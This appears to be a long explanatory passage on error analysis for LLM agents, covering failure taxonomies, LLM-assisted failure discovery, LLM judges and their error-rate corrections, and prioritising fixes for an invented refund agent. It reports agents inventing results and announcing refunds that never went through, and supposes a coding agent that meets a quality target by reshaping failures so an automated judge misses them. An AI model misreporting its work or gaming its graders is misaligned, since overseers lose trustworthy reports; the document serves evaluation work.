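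Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces with these modes and reached high agreement (a kappa of 0.88). But 15 traces give little evidence about rare modes, some of which may have appeared once or never. The annotators also knew the definitions far better than a new user would. The team later released a dataset of more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent systems and used a language model to label them.

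A failure mode can be common without causing many failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations, and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, the agent repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem. Incorrect verification separated the two groups much better, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Ranking the modes only by their frequency in failed runs would have put repetition first.

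The labels in the MAST dataset also give only the types of failure in a run, not the steps where they occurred or the reasons behind them. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore decided against using it to test their diagnostic tool in *Diagnosing with Insights*. A team that makes its own list can avoid this problem by storing the step number and a short quotation from the trace with each label.

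### Place, cause or missing skill

Bi and colleagues sort failures by where they appear in the trace. Reasoning failures include using the wrong context and overlooking relevant information. Control-flow failures include looping and stopping too early, and action failures include calling a tool incorrectly. The full scheme has ten modes, based on the group's reading of failed runs and on earlier lists, including MAST.

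*TRACE* bases its categories of failure on the abilities an agent lacks. Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues presented the study at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, after analysing around 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. The three categories are failures to match actions to plans, to monitor progress and to evaluate the outcome. The study links each category to skills such as tracking the state of a task, correcting oneself or following a policy.

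Sun and colleagues studied why Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.7, failed professional tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*. A language model wrote an "analysis card" for each failed run, with sections on the conclusion, the task, what the agent did right, what it did wrong, and the score. The model had to cite a file from the run for each claim and separate confirmed errors from guesses about their causes. A second model then read the card and assigned the failure to a category.

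| Main category | Subcategories | Share of classified failures |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Wrong strategy (30%); incomplete or abandoned work (17%) | 47% |
| Understanding | Gap in domain knowledge (25%); invented data or results (6%) | 31% |
| Execution | Wrong output format (10%); implementation bug (8%); failure in a graphical interface (4%) | 22% |

The definitions also include an infrastructure category, which covers timeouts and graphical interface failures. Sun and colleagues left timeouts out of the percentages and counted the interface failures in the execution category.

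Sun and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge, because understanding and approach together account for about three quarters of failures. Their categories support this only weakly. Wrong strategies, which they define as those that ignorance of the domain doesn't explain, are more common than gaps in domain knowledge. This is so even though they instructed the second model to choose the knowledge category whenever a domain expert would have avoided the mistake, and an expert would avoid most mistakes, including many careless ones. Merging categories after the count can thus seem to support a conclusion that the separate figures contradict.

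Li and colleagues record whether the agent, its environment or both caused each failure, along with the type of failure, the stage at which it occurred and the capability involved. In their example, a tool call keeps failing. If the agent repeats the call without using the error message, they attribute the failure to the agent's self-regulation, and a developer should look at retry limits and recovery. If the agent sent a valid request to an outside service that had changed, they label it an external tool failure, and the developer should check the connection to the service.

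The run in note 8 shows how much the choice of scheme matters, because the repair depends on whether the harness passed on the payment service's refusal or only its success code, status 200. A reader could plausibly label the two cases like this:

| Scheme | Divides failures by | Model saw the refusal | Model saw only "status 200" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Kind of breakdown | Incomplete or no verification | Incomplete or no verification |
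| Bi and colleagues | Place in the trace | Reasoning: overlooked information | Reasoning: insufficient context |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Missing skill | Outcome evaluation | Unclear, because the agent had no sign of a problem |
| Sun and colleagues | Root cause | Understanding: invented result | Infrastructure, though no subcategory fits |
| Li and colleagues | Responsibility, type, stage and capability | Agent: self-regulation during execution | Surroundings: tool failure during execution |

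Both cases get the same MAST label, so it wouldn't help the shop choose a repair. Bi and colleagues' labels separate the cases, but both labels fall under the main group "reasoning", so someone who saw only the main groups might blame the model for a fault in the harness.

A scheme based on skills suits people who train models, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use theirs to argue for training methods that give feedback on each step. The shop can't retrain a model it rents, so categories that identify the responsible component are more useful to it.

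### Published lists and home-grown ones

A published list saves time. It also lets researchers compare agents from different teams by sorting all their failures into the same categories. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), from the MAST team and IBM Research, applied MAST to agents that handle IT incidents in a benchmark called ITBench. The benchmark normally gives each agent a single success rate. With MAST, they could compare profiles of each agent's failures.

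However, a list may have no category for the failures a team actually has. Li and colleagues matched their 65 types to MAST's 14 modes and found that 63% of the failures they had collected from GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. They also inspected 50 failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, compared with 33 according to the type matching. Both methods suggest a large gap, but they gave the same result for only 36 of the 50 failures (a kappa of about 0.32). The overall share of failures outside MAST is therefore more credible than the judgment on any particular failure.

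Much of this gap comes from a difference in scope. MAST describes teams of agents, while Li and colleagues also included single agents, outside services and infrastructure. Every MAST mode matched at least one of their types, and they acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. The refund agent works alone, so those distinctions are of little use for sorting its failures, and categories about tools are more useful.

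MAST can fit poorly even for teams of agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that act for different people and keep private information. Some of their failures have no equivalent in MAST because they can arise only when agents have separate loyalties or secrets. Three MAST modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) don't arise in these teams because they require a shared process.

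People who stick to a published list may also stretch its labels. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of agents that anchored on a midpoint while trying to reach consensus. The paper notes that no MAST mode fits cleanly and picks mode 2.4 as the closest. It describes that mode as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, but MAST calls it information withholding. If two teams use the same label for such different behaviour, their counts aren't comparable, and the list loses its main advantage.

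The source of a list of failures affects what it contains. Li and colleagues found that failures in research papers were mostly about planning, reasoning and knowledge, while those on GitHub were mostly about running tools and connecting to other services. They caution that people may report different things in the two places. Even so, a developer who borrows a list from the research literature may find that it covers few tool failures. *Wink* (2026) similarly criticizes public lists of coding failures as too vague about a company's private tools, old code and internal procedures. Its own list came from developers working with more than a thousand tools inside one company.

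The MAST team has since argued for lists tailored to each agent. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, had language models build a separate list from the traces of agents in each of six domains. They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, the number of categories two lists share divided by the number of distinct categories in both:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

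The average overlap was 0.14. Two lists of 20 categories with that overlap would have about five in common. Some of the difference may come from wording or level of detail, because the overlap rose to 0.50 when the researchers mapped the categories to broad families. The domains seem to share general kinds of failure but differ in the specific ones, which developers usually need to know.

In another test, four language models labelled the same traces with two lists, and the researchers compared the results with experts' labels for broad areas of failure. Agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.68 with a list built from those traces and 0.52 with the 20 categories that Deshpande and colleagues had written by hand for the TRAIL collection. This is fairly strong evidence for tailored lists, since the experts had labelled the traces with the handwritten categories. MAST still did well as a fixed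 list. When an agent used a list to check its own coding work, it solved 35 of 50 tasks with the tailored list and 34 with MAST.

Lists of failure categories can also go out of date. An automated search redesigned one of Cemri and colleagues' agents over many rounds. Of the 28 categories in use partway through the search, 12 no longer matched any failures by the 92nd round.

A team's own list of failure categories can miss important failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building categories from local traces, but it also reports that an early list left out the failures that dominated one project. Public lists covered related failures, so someone on that project could have noticed the omission by reading one.

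The order in which a team uses the two sources therefore matters. The hamel.dev guide describes an agent that hands refunds over to a person exactly as the policy requires. A reviewer with a checklist would pass these runs, while one who read them without it might notice how frustrating the handover was for customers. The shop's reviewer would do best to build categories from the notes first, then go through a published list and consider whether each failure mode could have occurred unnoticed. To compare its agent with others, the shop can record the nearest published label in an extra column.

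### When a run fits several categories

Agents often fail in more than one way in a single run. Deshpande and colleagues marked an average of 5.7 errors per trace, so giving each trace a single label would leave out 82% of them. Many of those errors may have been harmless, but a team still needs a rule for which ones to count.

*Pairing Matters* (2026), a study of coding agents, sorted 1,100 failed runs using an ordered list of five definitions. For each run, reviewers read down the list and assigned the first definition that fitted. This is quick and the counts add up to the number of runs, but each category's count depends on the order of the list. Suppose that in two of the shop's three runs with a skipped policy check, the agent also told the customer the wrong amount. "Paid without checking the policy" gets all three runs if it comes first in the list, but only one if "misstated a completed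 refund" comes before it.

A main label with secondary ones keeps more information. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reviewed 263 failures this way. Reviewers gave the main label to the earliest mistake that the evidence supported and that explained the outcome. They added secondary labels for separate problems, such as testing a substitute for the feature users would run. In the shop's case, "misstated a completed refund" would be the main label for eight runs and a secondary label for two. The developers would know that the problem affected ten runs, and that correcting the messages would still leave two of those customers with refunds they shouldn't have received.

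Sorting also requires a rule for errors that the agent corrected. *Aegis* (2025), which sorted 142 failed traces, labelled the first subtask that the agent didn't complete and ignored slips, such as a mistyped command, that the agent fixed and that didn't affect the result. By that rule, the refund agent's faulty order search in the toaster run wouldn't count. The shop may still want to record such slips separately if they make customers wait.

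### An "other" category that grows too large

Every list needs an "other" category for failures that don't fit, but a large one hides whatever is in it. If it held nine of the shop's 30 failures, it would be the biggest category and nobody would know what to repair.

Part of the trouble is that "other" often mixes runs whose failure is unclear with runs whose failure is clear but fits no existing category. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses "other / unresolved" for the first kind, where the trace doesn't support a more specific label or a reader can't separate several possible causes. More detailed records might resolve these. The failure in note 3 is of the second kind. The shop should label the first kind "unclear from the trace" and the second "no category yet", so that when either number grows, it can tell whether it needs better logging or a longer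 list of categories.

Li and colleagues set aside GitHub failures that matched none of their definitions. They added a new type only when several of these failures showed the same mechanism and no existing type could cover it. After each change, they rechecked the records they had already labelled, and they stopped revising when they found no more recurring mechanisms that lacked a type. If the shop's product search failed on a second customer's wording, that would be a reason to look for more such cases and perhaps to add the type "search missed an existing order".

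### Splitting too finely

Finding detailed failure categories takes far more traces than finding broad ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into six broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels, then tested how many of these would appear in smaller samples.

| Failed runs sampled | Broad and narrower categories found | Detailed labels found |
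|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 80.8% |
| 200 | All | 91.9% |
| 500 | All | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | All | 99.2% |

Fifty failed runs covered every category at the two broader levels, but only about 21 of the 26 detailed labels. One of the last labels to appear was for an agent misreading a tool's output, an error that could matter a great deal to a shop that relies on a payment service.

Finding one example of a label is also much easier than measuring how common the label is. If the shop's reviewer divided the 12 policy failures into six types of two runs each, each type would make up 2% of the 100 runs, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 7%, so the developers couldn't rank the types with any confidence. Readers would also have more boundaries between types to disagree about.

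A two-level list avoids much of this. The shop can count "wrong policy rule" as one category and keep the details, such as which rule the agent confused with which, in the notes. If the category later grows to 40 runs, the reviewer can split it without rereading every trace.

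## Using language models to read runs and count failures

The shop's expert has read 100 of the month's 5,000 runs. A language model could read the other 4,900 in a few hours. Developers give models three jobs in error analysis besides searching for the decisive step. A model that does one of them well may do another badly.

| Job | What the model produces for the invented shop | Result of a mistake |
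|---|---|---|
| Discovering unknown failures | A new category, such as "search missed an existing order" | Nobody looks for a failure that the model overlooked |
| Choosing what a person reads next | Ten runs for the expert to read today | The expert spends an hour on ordinary runs |
| Labelling runs with known failures | A yes or no for one failure in each of 5,000 runs | The count is wrong, and the team may repair the wrong thing |

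### Discovering failures that nobody has named

*What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), an article by Atla, which sells evaluation tools, recommends building a list of failures from the agent's own traces, as the MAST team does. Building a list this way takes a lot of reading.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, handed this reading to language models. Their system, AutoTraceGT, repeats open and axial coding in rounds:

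1. The system draws 30 runs at random.
2. One model reads each run and writes short descriptions of what the agent did, with step numbers and a quotation for each. It takes long runs in pieces of 50 messages and carries notes from one piece to the next.
3. A second model groups the round's descriptions into categories and defines them. The system also records whether each category's examples came from successful runs, failed runs or both.
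4. A third model compares the new categories with the list so far. It can add a category, merge it into an existing one, split one or flag a problem. Its instructions tell it to merge wherever an existing category fits.
5. The rounds end when additions make up less than a fifth of the third model's changes twice in a row. A fourth model then writes an overall explanation of why runs fail.

This stopping rule is looser than the saturation that human readers aim for, since nearly one in five changes can still be a new category. In 12 trials on software engineering runs, though, the lists had usually settled further, and new categories made up a median of 6% of the changes in the last round.

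Lu and colleagues tested the lists against ones that experts had already written for three collections of failed runs. AutoTraceGT recovered 73–91% of the failure modes the experts had listed. The table also shows a simpler method, in which the same model read as many runs as would fit in one prompt and wrote a list in a single pass.

| Tasks | Failed runs | Experts' modes recovered by AutoTraceGT | Recovered in a single pass | Runs whose expert explanation AutoTraceGT's list covered |
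|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 100 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| Research questions (GAIA) | 50 | 73.7% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 50 | 90.9% | 63.6% | 87.9% |

The recovery figures are approximate, since 90.9% can't be a share of the ten expert modes listed for WebShop. Working in rounds still clearly helped, but on two of the three collections AutoTraceGT missed about a quarter of what the experts had found. At that rate it would miss one or two of the six named categories on the shop's list. The last column is more worrying for research questions, because in 21 of the 50 runs the list had no category for what the expert thought had gone wrong.

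GPT-5 decided whether two categories matched, so these scores depend on its judgement. Two graduate students judged 100 of the same pairs without seeing its decisions. They agreed with GPT-5 (kappas of 0.66 and 0.76) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.74). On the 87 pairs where the students agreed with each other, they overturned seven of GPT-5's "no match" decisions and one "match", so AutoTraceGT probably recovered slightly more than the table shows.

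AutoTraceGT also produced 17 categories with no counterpart on the experts' lists. The students judged that all 17 described real behaviour, and both called 14 of them failures. One covers agents that announce a new plan and then carry on as before. The experts had sorted failures by faculty, such as planning or action, and this category falls between those two. The experts' lists were therefore incomplete too, so a team that has already read its traces could still learn from a model's list.

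### When a model merges too much

A failure can also be missed when a model files it under a broad category. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag". If a model groups these complaints with other problems under "performance issues", the team may never notice that slow responses keep recurring.

The merge-first rule in AutoTraceGT risks grouping different failures together. In one set of software runs, the system created a category called "edit application errors" with 9 supporting descriptions. By the tenth version of the list, the category had absorbed ten proposed categories and held 84 descriptions. Some described edits to the wrong file, and others described edits that broke the code's syntax. A developer would want to count these separately, because a syntax checker would catch many of the syntax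 errors but few of the edits to the wrong file. When Lu and colleagues told the model to give adding and merging equal weight, the list grew from 20 categories to 26.

Their prediction test suggests that the categories are more useful for some kinds of work than others. They had models look for each category in the first half of a run, then trained a program to predict from the results whether the run would fail. For software engineering, AutoTraceGT's categories predicted failure better than a list that a model had written from a few example runs, and this held for all four models that did the work. For customer service, which is closest to the refund agent's work, AutoTraceGT's categories were worse than that list for all four models. Using both lists together often gave the best predictions.

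Producing a full list with GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91. Lu and colleagues estimate that paying a person $25 an hour to spend eight minutes on each run would cost $3.33 per run, or $333 for the shop's sample of 100. A team can therefore afford to build several lists with different models and compare them. Agreement between the lists is only limited evidence that they are right, because the models may overlook the same things. For this reason, Lu and colleagues advise treating the categories as hypotheses for a person to review.

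### From a recurring failure to its cause

Google's AQuA (Ambient Quality Agent) diagnoses failures as well as finding them. According to InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026), it analyses sessions from agents in live use, verifies that a pattern of failure recurs, and then looks for the cause in a saved copy of the code that was running. The saved copy matters because developers may have changed the code since. In the invented kettle run, where the agent announced a refund that the payment service had refused, such a system could check whether the harness in use that day had passed the refusal on to the model.

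Google's developers changed an agent's prompts and replayed 32 sessions. The agent bypassed seat selection in 2 sessions, down from 15, and left out a dietary preference in none, down from 7. Both drops are too large to attribute to chance, but some failures may remain. The 95% interval for the true failure rate is about 2% to 20% for seat selection and 0% to 11% for dietary preferences. If the developers wrote the new prompts after looking at these same sessions, sessions with new customers would be a harder test.

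The replay measures how well the repairs worked. To find out how many failures AQuA overlooked, someone would have to read the sessions independently and compare their findings with AQuA's.

### A trial of Anthropic's tool

By September 2026, Anthropic had added two commands, `build_eval` and `hill-climb`, to a plugin for Claude Code, its coding agent. With these commands, Claude helps a developer build evals, check the graders and then improve an application against the evals. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes trying the plugin with a colleague, Isaac Flath, on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant.

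Claude began by listing several possible failures and asking the two men to choose one to turn into an eval. It recommended the rules for transferring calls. The men hadn't yet read the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether transfers were a real problem or an important one. They accepted the recommendation because they expected most users to accept it.

Next, Claude asked them to skim a long text file of conversations and report any wrong labels in a separate chat. Later it showed them only total counts and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which nobody could tell from the totals. They eventually had Claude build a small web app where they could read a conversation and correct its label in the same place.

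The resulting eval combined four checks into a single pass-or-fail result. The first, whether the assistant asked for confirmation exactly once before a transfer, takes some judgement. The other three were whether it spoke between the caller's consent and the transfer, spoke during or after the transfer, or mentioned the workings of its tools aloud. Husain would have used ordinary code for those three, and would at least have kept them separate from the first. If the combined score dropped, a developer wouldn't know which of the four checks was failing more often.

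Husain was much more impressed by the plugin as a discovery tool. It found problems with handoffs to people, formatting and voice calls, and he calls this the strongest performance he has seen from a tool that looks for issues in one go. Citing work by his consultancy, Parlance Labs, he writes that other automated approaches had been unable to find such issues. According to hamel.dev, *Do Automated Evals Work?*, a Parlance Labs study, compared automated evals with people's labels on 100 traces.

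This is a single trial, and Husain doesn't count the issues that Claude found or missed. He also offers his own eval instructions for coding agents and prefers them. But the main weakness he describes isn't a matter of taste, because the tool asked users for decisions before they had the information to make them. He says that Anthropic stresses looking at the data in its announcement, and that the plugin's author told him he would revise the plugin.

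hamel.dev's *Selecting The Right AI Evals Tool* is more suspicious of tools in which one AI agent writes the scoring criteria and then immediately applies them. A gap in the criteria then becomes a gap in the scores. If a model wrote criteria for the refund agent that covered only the tone and clarity of its messages, an agent that announced refunds it had never made could score close to 100%.

### Choosing what a person reads next

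A model can also speed up error analysis without deciding what counts as a failure. Husain's *Automating Error Analysis* (2026) describes Error Discovery, a tool Shankar built in which a person reads runs and writes notes in a review application while an AI agent updates the list of failure modes. When a new pattern appears, the agent checks the earlier records for it. It then picks the next runs to show, based on the notes so far.

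In Shankar's demonstration, Claude Code first sorts the traces into clusters and chooses examples from each. A small program monitors the person's notes file, and each new note prompts Claude to revise the list and look for either similar cases or different ones. Machine learning researchers call this active learning because the system selects the examples whose labels would help it most.

Suppose the shop's expert writes the note about the coffee maker that the order search missed. Claude could search the other 4,900 runs for an empty order search followed by a refusal, and find a dozen. The expert might reject nine because those customers had no order, and keep the other three. The single case in the "other" category would then become a failure mode with four examples.

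Rechecking earlier runs also helps with criteria drift, because Claude can find the runs that a new rule affects and ask the expert to judge them again.

A poor suggestion does little harm because the expert spends only a minute on it and makes the final judgment. But the model may keep suggesting runs with the kinds of failure it has already seen, so every batch still needs some random runs. Husain describes how the method works but doesn't measure how many more failures people find with it. A team could measure this by having the expert spend one afternoon on random runs and another on suggested ones, then comparing the number of new failure modes found.

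### Labelling known failures with a judge

Once a category has a clear definition, a model can apply it to every run, but developers should first see whether ordinary code can do it. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a policy search came before each refund. Husain points out that such a check needs no human labels, only examples that should pass and examples that should fail.

Other failures require interpretation. Suppose the shop wants to know how often the agent's decision to pay or refuse contradicts the refund policy, given the order it chose. The expert found 15 such runs among the first 100. It would be hard to write a program that works out from a customer's message whether her lamp arrived broken or she just disliked it. An LLM judge can usually tell the difference. The judge is a model prompted to answer a single yes-or-no question, in this case whether the decision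 contradicts the policy.

Before trusting a judge, developers compare its answers with an expert's. Husain recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples for each failure mode and dividing them into three sets. The shop could divide 200 labelled runs like this:

| Set | Share that Husain recommends | Runs at the invented shop | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10–20% | 20 | Examples to include in the judge's prompt |
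| Development | 40–45% | 90 | Finding and correcting the judge's mistakes |
| Test | 40–45% | 90 | One final check |

Developers run the judge on the development set, read the cases where it disagrees with the expert, change the prompt and try again. After many rounds, the prompt may fit the quirks of those 90 runs and do worse on new ones, even though it contains none of the 90. Developers can detect this with the test set, but only if nobody has used that set to make a decision. If the judge scores much worse on the test set than on the development set, they have to revise the judge and label a fresh test set.

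Husain advises reading some of the disagreements between the judge and the expert by hand before letting software tune the prompt, because the fault may not be in the prompt's wording. A judge that isn't given the delivery date will make mistakes about the return period however well the prompt describes the policy, and sometimes the expert's label is wrong. The most common mistake he sees is asking one judge to catch many kinds of error, and he recommends a separate judge for each.

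### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose the shop's judge gives these answers on the 90 test runs, of which the expert had labelled 40 as failures.

| Expert's label (invented data) | Judge: failure | Judge: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| No failure | 4 | 46 | 50 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches, here 34 of 40, or 0.85. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good runs that it correctly passes, here 46 of 50, or 0.92. Some teams count a pass as the "positive" result, which swaps the two rates, so comparing judges requires checking which definition each team used.

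The judge agrees with the expert on 80 of the 90 runs, or 89%. This figure combines missed failures and false alarms, and it changes with the share of failures in the sample. It is almost useless when the failure is rare. In the shop's first sample, the agent reported success after a tool error in 1 run of 100. A judge that never flagged anything would miss that failure but still agree with the expert on the other 99 runs. A judge with a TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.92 would be more useful, yet it would agree with the expert on only about 92% of such runs.

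When a failure is rare, false alarms can also outnumber the real failures a judge flags. If 50 of the month's 5,000 runs contained this failure, a judge with those rates would flag about 42 of them, along with 396 of the 4,950 runs without it. Only about one flagged run in ten would contain the failure. The judge may still save the expert a lot of reading, by leaving 438 runs to check instead of 5,000. But using the share of flagged runs as the failure rate would give nearly 9% instead of 1%.

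### Correcting the count

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the total. Let *θ* be the true share of runs with the failure. The judge flags a share TPR of those runs and, by mistake, a share 1 − TNR of the others. The flagged share *q* is therefore:

*q* = *θ* × TPR + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives *q* = *θ* × (TPR + TNR − 1) + 1 − TNR, and so:

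*θ* = (*q* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose the judge of policy decisions flags 20% of the month's 5,000 runs. The estimated true failure rate is (0.20 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.77, or 15.6%. This is close to the 15 in 100 that the expert found by reading.

| Estimated number of runs (invented data) | Judge: failure | Judge: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 662 | 117 | 779 |
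| No failure | 338 | 3,883 | 4,221 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

The correction fixes the failure count but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. About a third of the 1,000 flagged runs are false alarms, and 117 of the 4,000 runs marked as passing are real failures. A developer who wants to refund customers still has to check the flagged runs one at a time.

The formula fails if TPR + TNR is 1, because the judge then flags good and bad runs equally often, so its answers carry no information. The formula can also give impossible results, such as an estimate of −1.3% if the judge flagged 7% of runs, since false alarms alone should account for 8%. The true rate is then probably close to zero, or the judge makes fewer false alarms on these runs than it did in the test.

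The estimate is also less certain than 5,000 runs would suggest, because the TPR and TNR come from only 90. If the shop labelled *n*₁ failures and *n*₀ good runs for the test and ran the judge on *N* others, the approximate standard error is:

SE = √( *q*(1 − *q*)/*N* + (1 − *θ*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*n*₀ + *θ*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁ ) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With *N* = 5,000, *n*₀ = 50 and *n*₁ = 40, this comes to 4.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 24%. Running the judge on ten times as many runs would barely narrow the interval. About nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the TNR, so the shop would do better to label more good runs. With 200 labeled good runs instead of 50, the interval would shrink to about 11% to 20%.

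An expert who labelled 90 random runs and found the same rate would get an interval of about 8% to 23%, slightly narrower than the judge's. So the shop gains nothing from the judge if it only wants to estimate one rate once, since the expert could do that with the same number of labels. The judge becomes worthwhile when the shop wants a new count every month or wants to find the individual customers.

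The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often on the month's runs as it did in the test. This may not be true if the expert found the 40 failures by searching for obvious signs, because the judge will probably catch obvious cases more often than subtle ones. A new model or a rewritten returns policy can change both rates, and the expert would then have to label new examples. Husain gives this upkeep, and the 100 or more labels needed at the start, as reasons to build judges only for failures that persist after simple repairs.

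### What still needs a person

Experts don't always agree on what counts as a failure. In hamel.dev's *Case Study: Putting Evals Into Production*, a team building an educational assistant had two people label its output, and they agreed less often than they would have by chance. The team hadn't defined good work clearly enough, so testing a judge against those labels wouldn't have shown whether it was accurate. The team rewrote the criteria with its teaching experts and labelled the data again. It could then use a coding agent to write judges and check them against the new labels.

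The expert's labels also matter more when software acts on a judge's verdicts. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* describes instructions that have a coding agent prepare test data, then repeat the later stages until quality scores from automated graders reach a target. If the shop did this with its judge of policy decisions, the coding agent could reach the target either by preventing the failures or by changing them into a form that the judge misses. The shop would notice the difference only if the expert kept labelling some runs without seeing the judge's answers.

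Many companies are ready to remove that person. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys of organizations that use autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% said they already let some changes go live on automated evaluation results alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop may partly reflect differences in who answered, but even 56% is high given how few teams know what their judges miss.

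The case for having people read runs to discover failures is weaker than it was. AutoTraceGT used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and found most of the failures that experts had found, along with real ones they had missed. Current models may well find more. However, the comparison covered research collections, in which success is fairly well defined. A refund agent can follow every written rule and still annoy customers, and a model given only the rules may not report it. A company could get better evidence by having experts and a current model separately read the same random sample of its runs, then asking other experts to judge every proposed failure without knowing who had found it. If the model missed nothing serious in several such comparisons, people could safely read far less.

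A single team can do a small version of this. Suppose the shop's expert and a model each build a list from the same 100 runs without seeing the other's. The expert finds 10 failure modes, the model finds 12, and 8 appear on both lists. The team can then estimate how many both missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from two separate catches. The model found 8 of the expert's 10, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the failure modes, its 12 would put the total at 15. The two lists together hold 14, which leaves about one that both missed. The true number is probably higher, because the subtle failures that one reader misses are hard for the other to spot too.

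## Deciding what to fix first

The refund agent's most common failure, accounting for 8 of the 30 failed runs, is misdescribing a refund that went through correctly. Developers who ranked failures by count would fix this first, although these customers already have their money. Counts are a sound starting point but don't capture every kind of severity, as Vo (2025) notes in *Hamel Husain's Guide to AI Quality with Error Analysis and Claude Workflows*. The developers could also estimate how much each failure costs the shop in wrong payments, staff time and lost customers, and how long each repair would take.

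| Failure mode (invented figures) | Runs in 100 | Harm per failure | Harm per 100 runs | Days to repair | Harm avoided per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated a completed refund | 8 | £3 | £24 | 1 | £24 |
| Used the wrong policy rule | 7 | £25 | £175 | 5 | £35 |
| Picked an order without asking | 5 | £20 | £100 | 2 | £50 |
| Miscounted the return period | 5 | £15 | £75 | 1 | £75 |
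| Paid without checking the policy | 3 | £60 | £180 | 0.5 | £360 |
| Reported success after a tool error | 1 | £80 | £80 | 0.5 | £160 |
| Search missed an existing order | 1 | £20 | £20 | 0.5 | £40 |

Expected harm is the number of failures multiplied by the harm per failure. Ranking by expected harm moves the skipped policy check from fifth place to first and the misstated refund from first to sixth. Dividing expected harm by the days each repair takes changes the order again. The wrong policy rule does almost as much harm as the skipped check, but it falls to sixth because its repair takes a week, and the misstated refund falls to last.

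### False precision

The amounts in pounds are guesses, and small errors in them can change the ranking. If a skipped check cost £55 instead of £60, the wrong policy rule would do more harm. The counts are uncertain too, since three skipped checks in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 8.5%, or roughly £60 to £510 of harm per 100 runs. The misstated refund's low rank is much less likely to change, because each false message would have to cost £22.50, more than seven times the guess, to do as much harm as the skipped checks. It is often more useful to work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision than to refine the guess.

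Teams that can't estimate the cost of failures in money sometimes rate severity on a scale. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method for ranking risks, people commonly rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. A report on quality checks in particle therapy, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), warns that this multiplication isn't formally valid. The ratings only put failures in order, so a severity rating of 8 needn't mean twice the harm of a 4. A severe, rare failure rated 9 × 2 × 2 gets the same score, 36, as a minor, frequent one rated 3 × 6 × 2.

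Simple labels have the same problem once someone attaches numbers to them. Suppose the shop rates the wrong policy rule as medium and the skipped check as high. If medium counts as 2 and high as 3, the wrong rule scores higher, 14 to 9. If medium counts as 3 and high as 10, the skipped check scores higher, 30 to 21.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity when they tested 15 models, and acknowledged that such choices are subjective. In their simulated customer service tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. They calculate a safety score as:

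safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs gets a safety score of 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. A shop might release the first agent but not the second. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability average, where good results on other measures could hide a rare disaster.

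### Release-blocking and tolerable failures

A simpler rule is to divide failures into those that should stop a release and those the team can tolerate for now. For each group, hamel.dev suggests reporting a separate "pass all" rate, the share of runs that pass every check in that group. The guide discourages complicated weighted scores because a team can't tell what improved for users when a score rises from 3.2 to 3.7.

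The team still has to decide which failures block a release. It can ask four questions based on the severity criteria in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026): How far could the harm spread? Can anyone undo it? How much was the agent doing on its own? Would someone notice before the harm occurred? The paper describes its severity ratings as illustrative and not empirically validated.

The shop might block a release if the agent pays without checking the policy or announces a refund that the payment service refused. The agent paid without checking in five of the 100 invented runs, including two in which the customer happened to qualify, and announced a refused refund in one. The pass-all rate for blocking failures is therefore 94%. The rate for tolerable failures is 74%, going by each run's main label. The developers should work on the blocking failures until they stop, even though the tolerable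 group is more than four times as large.

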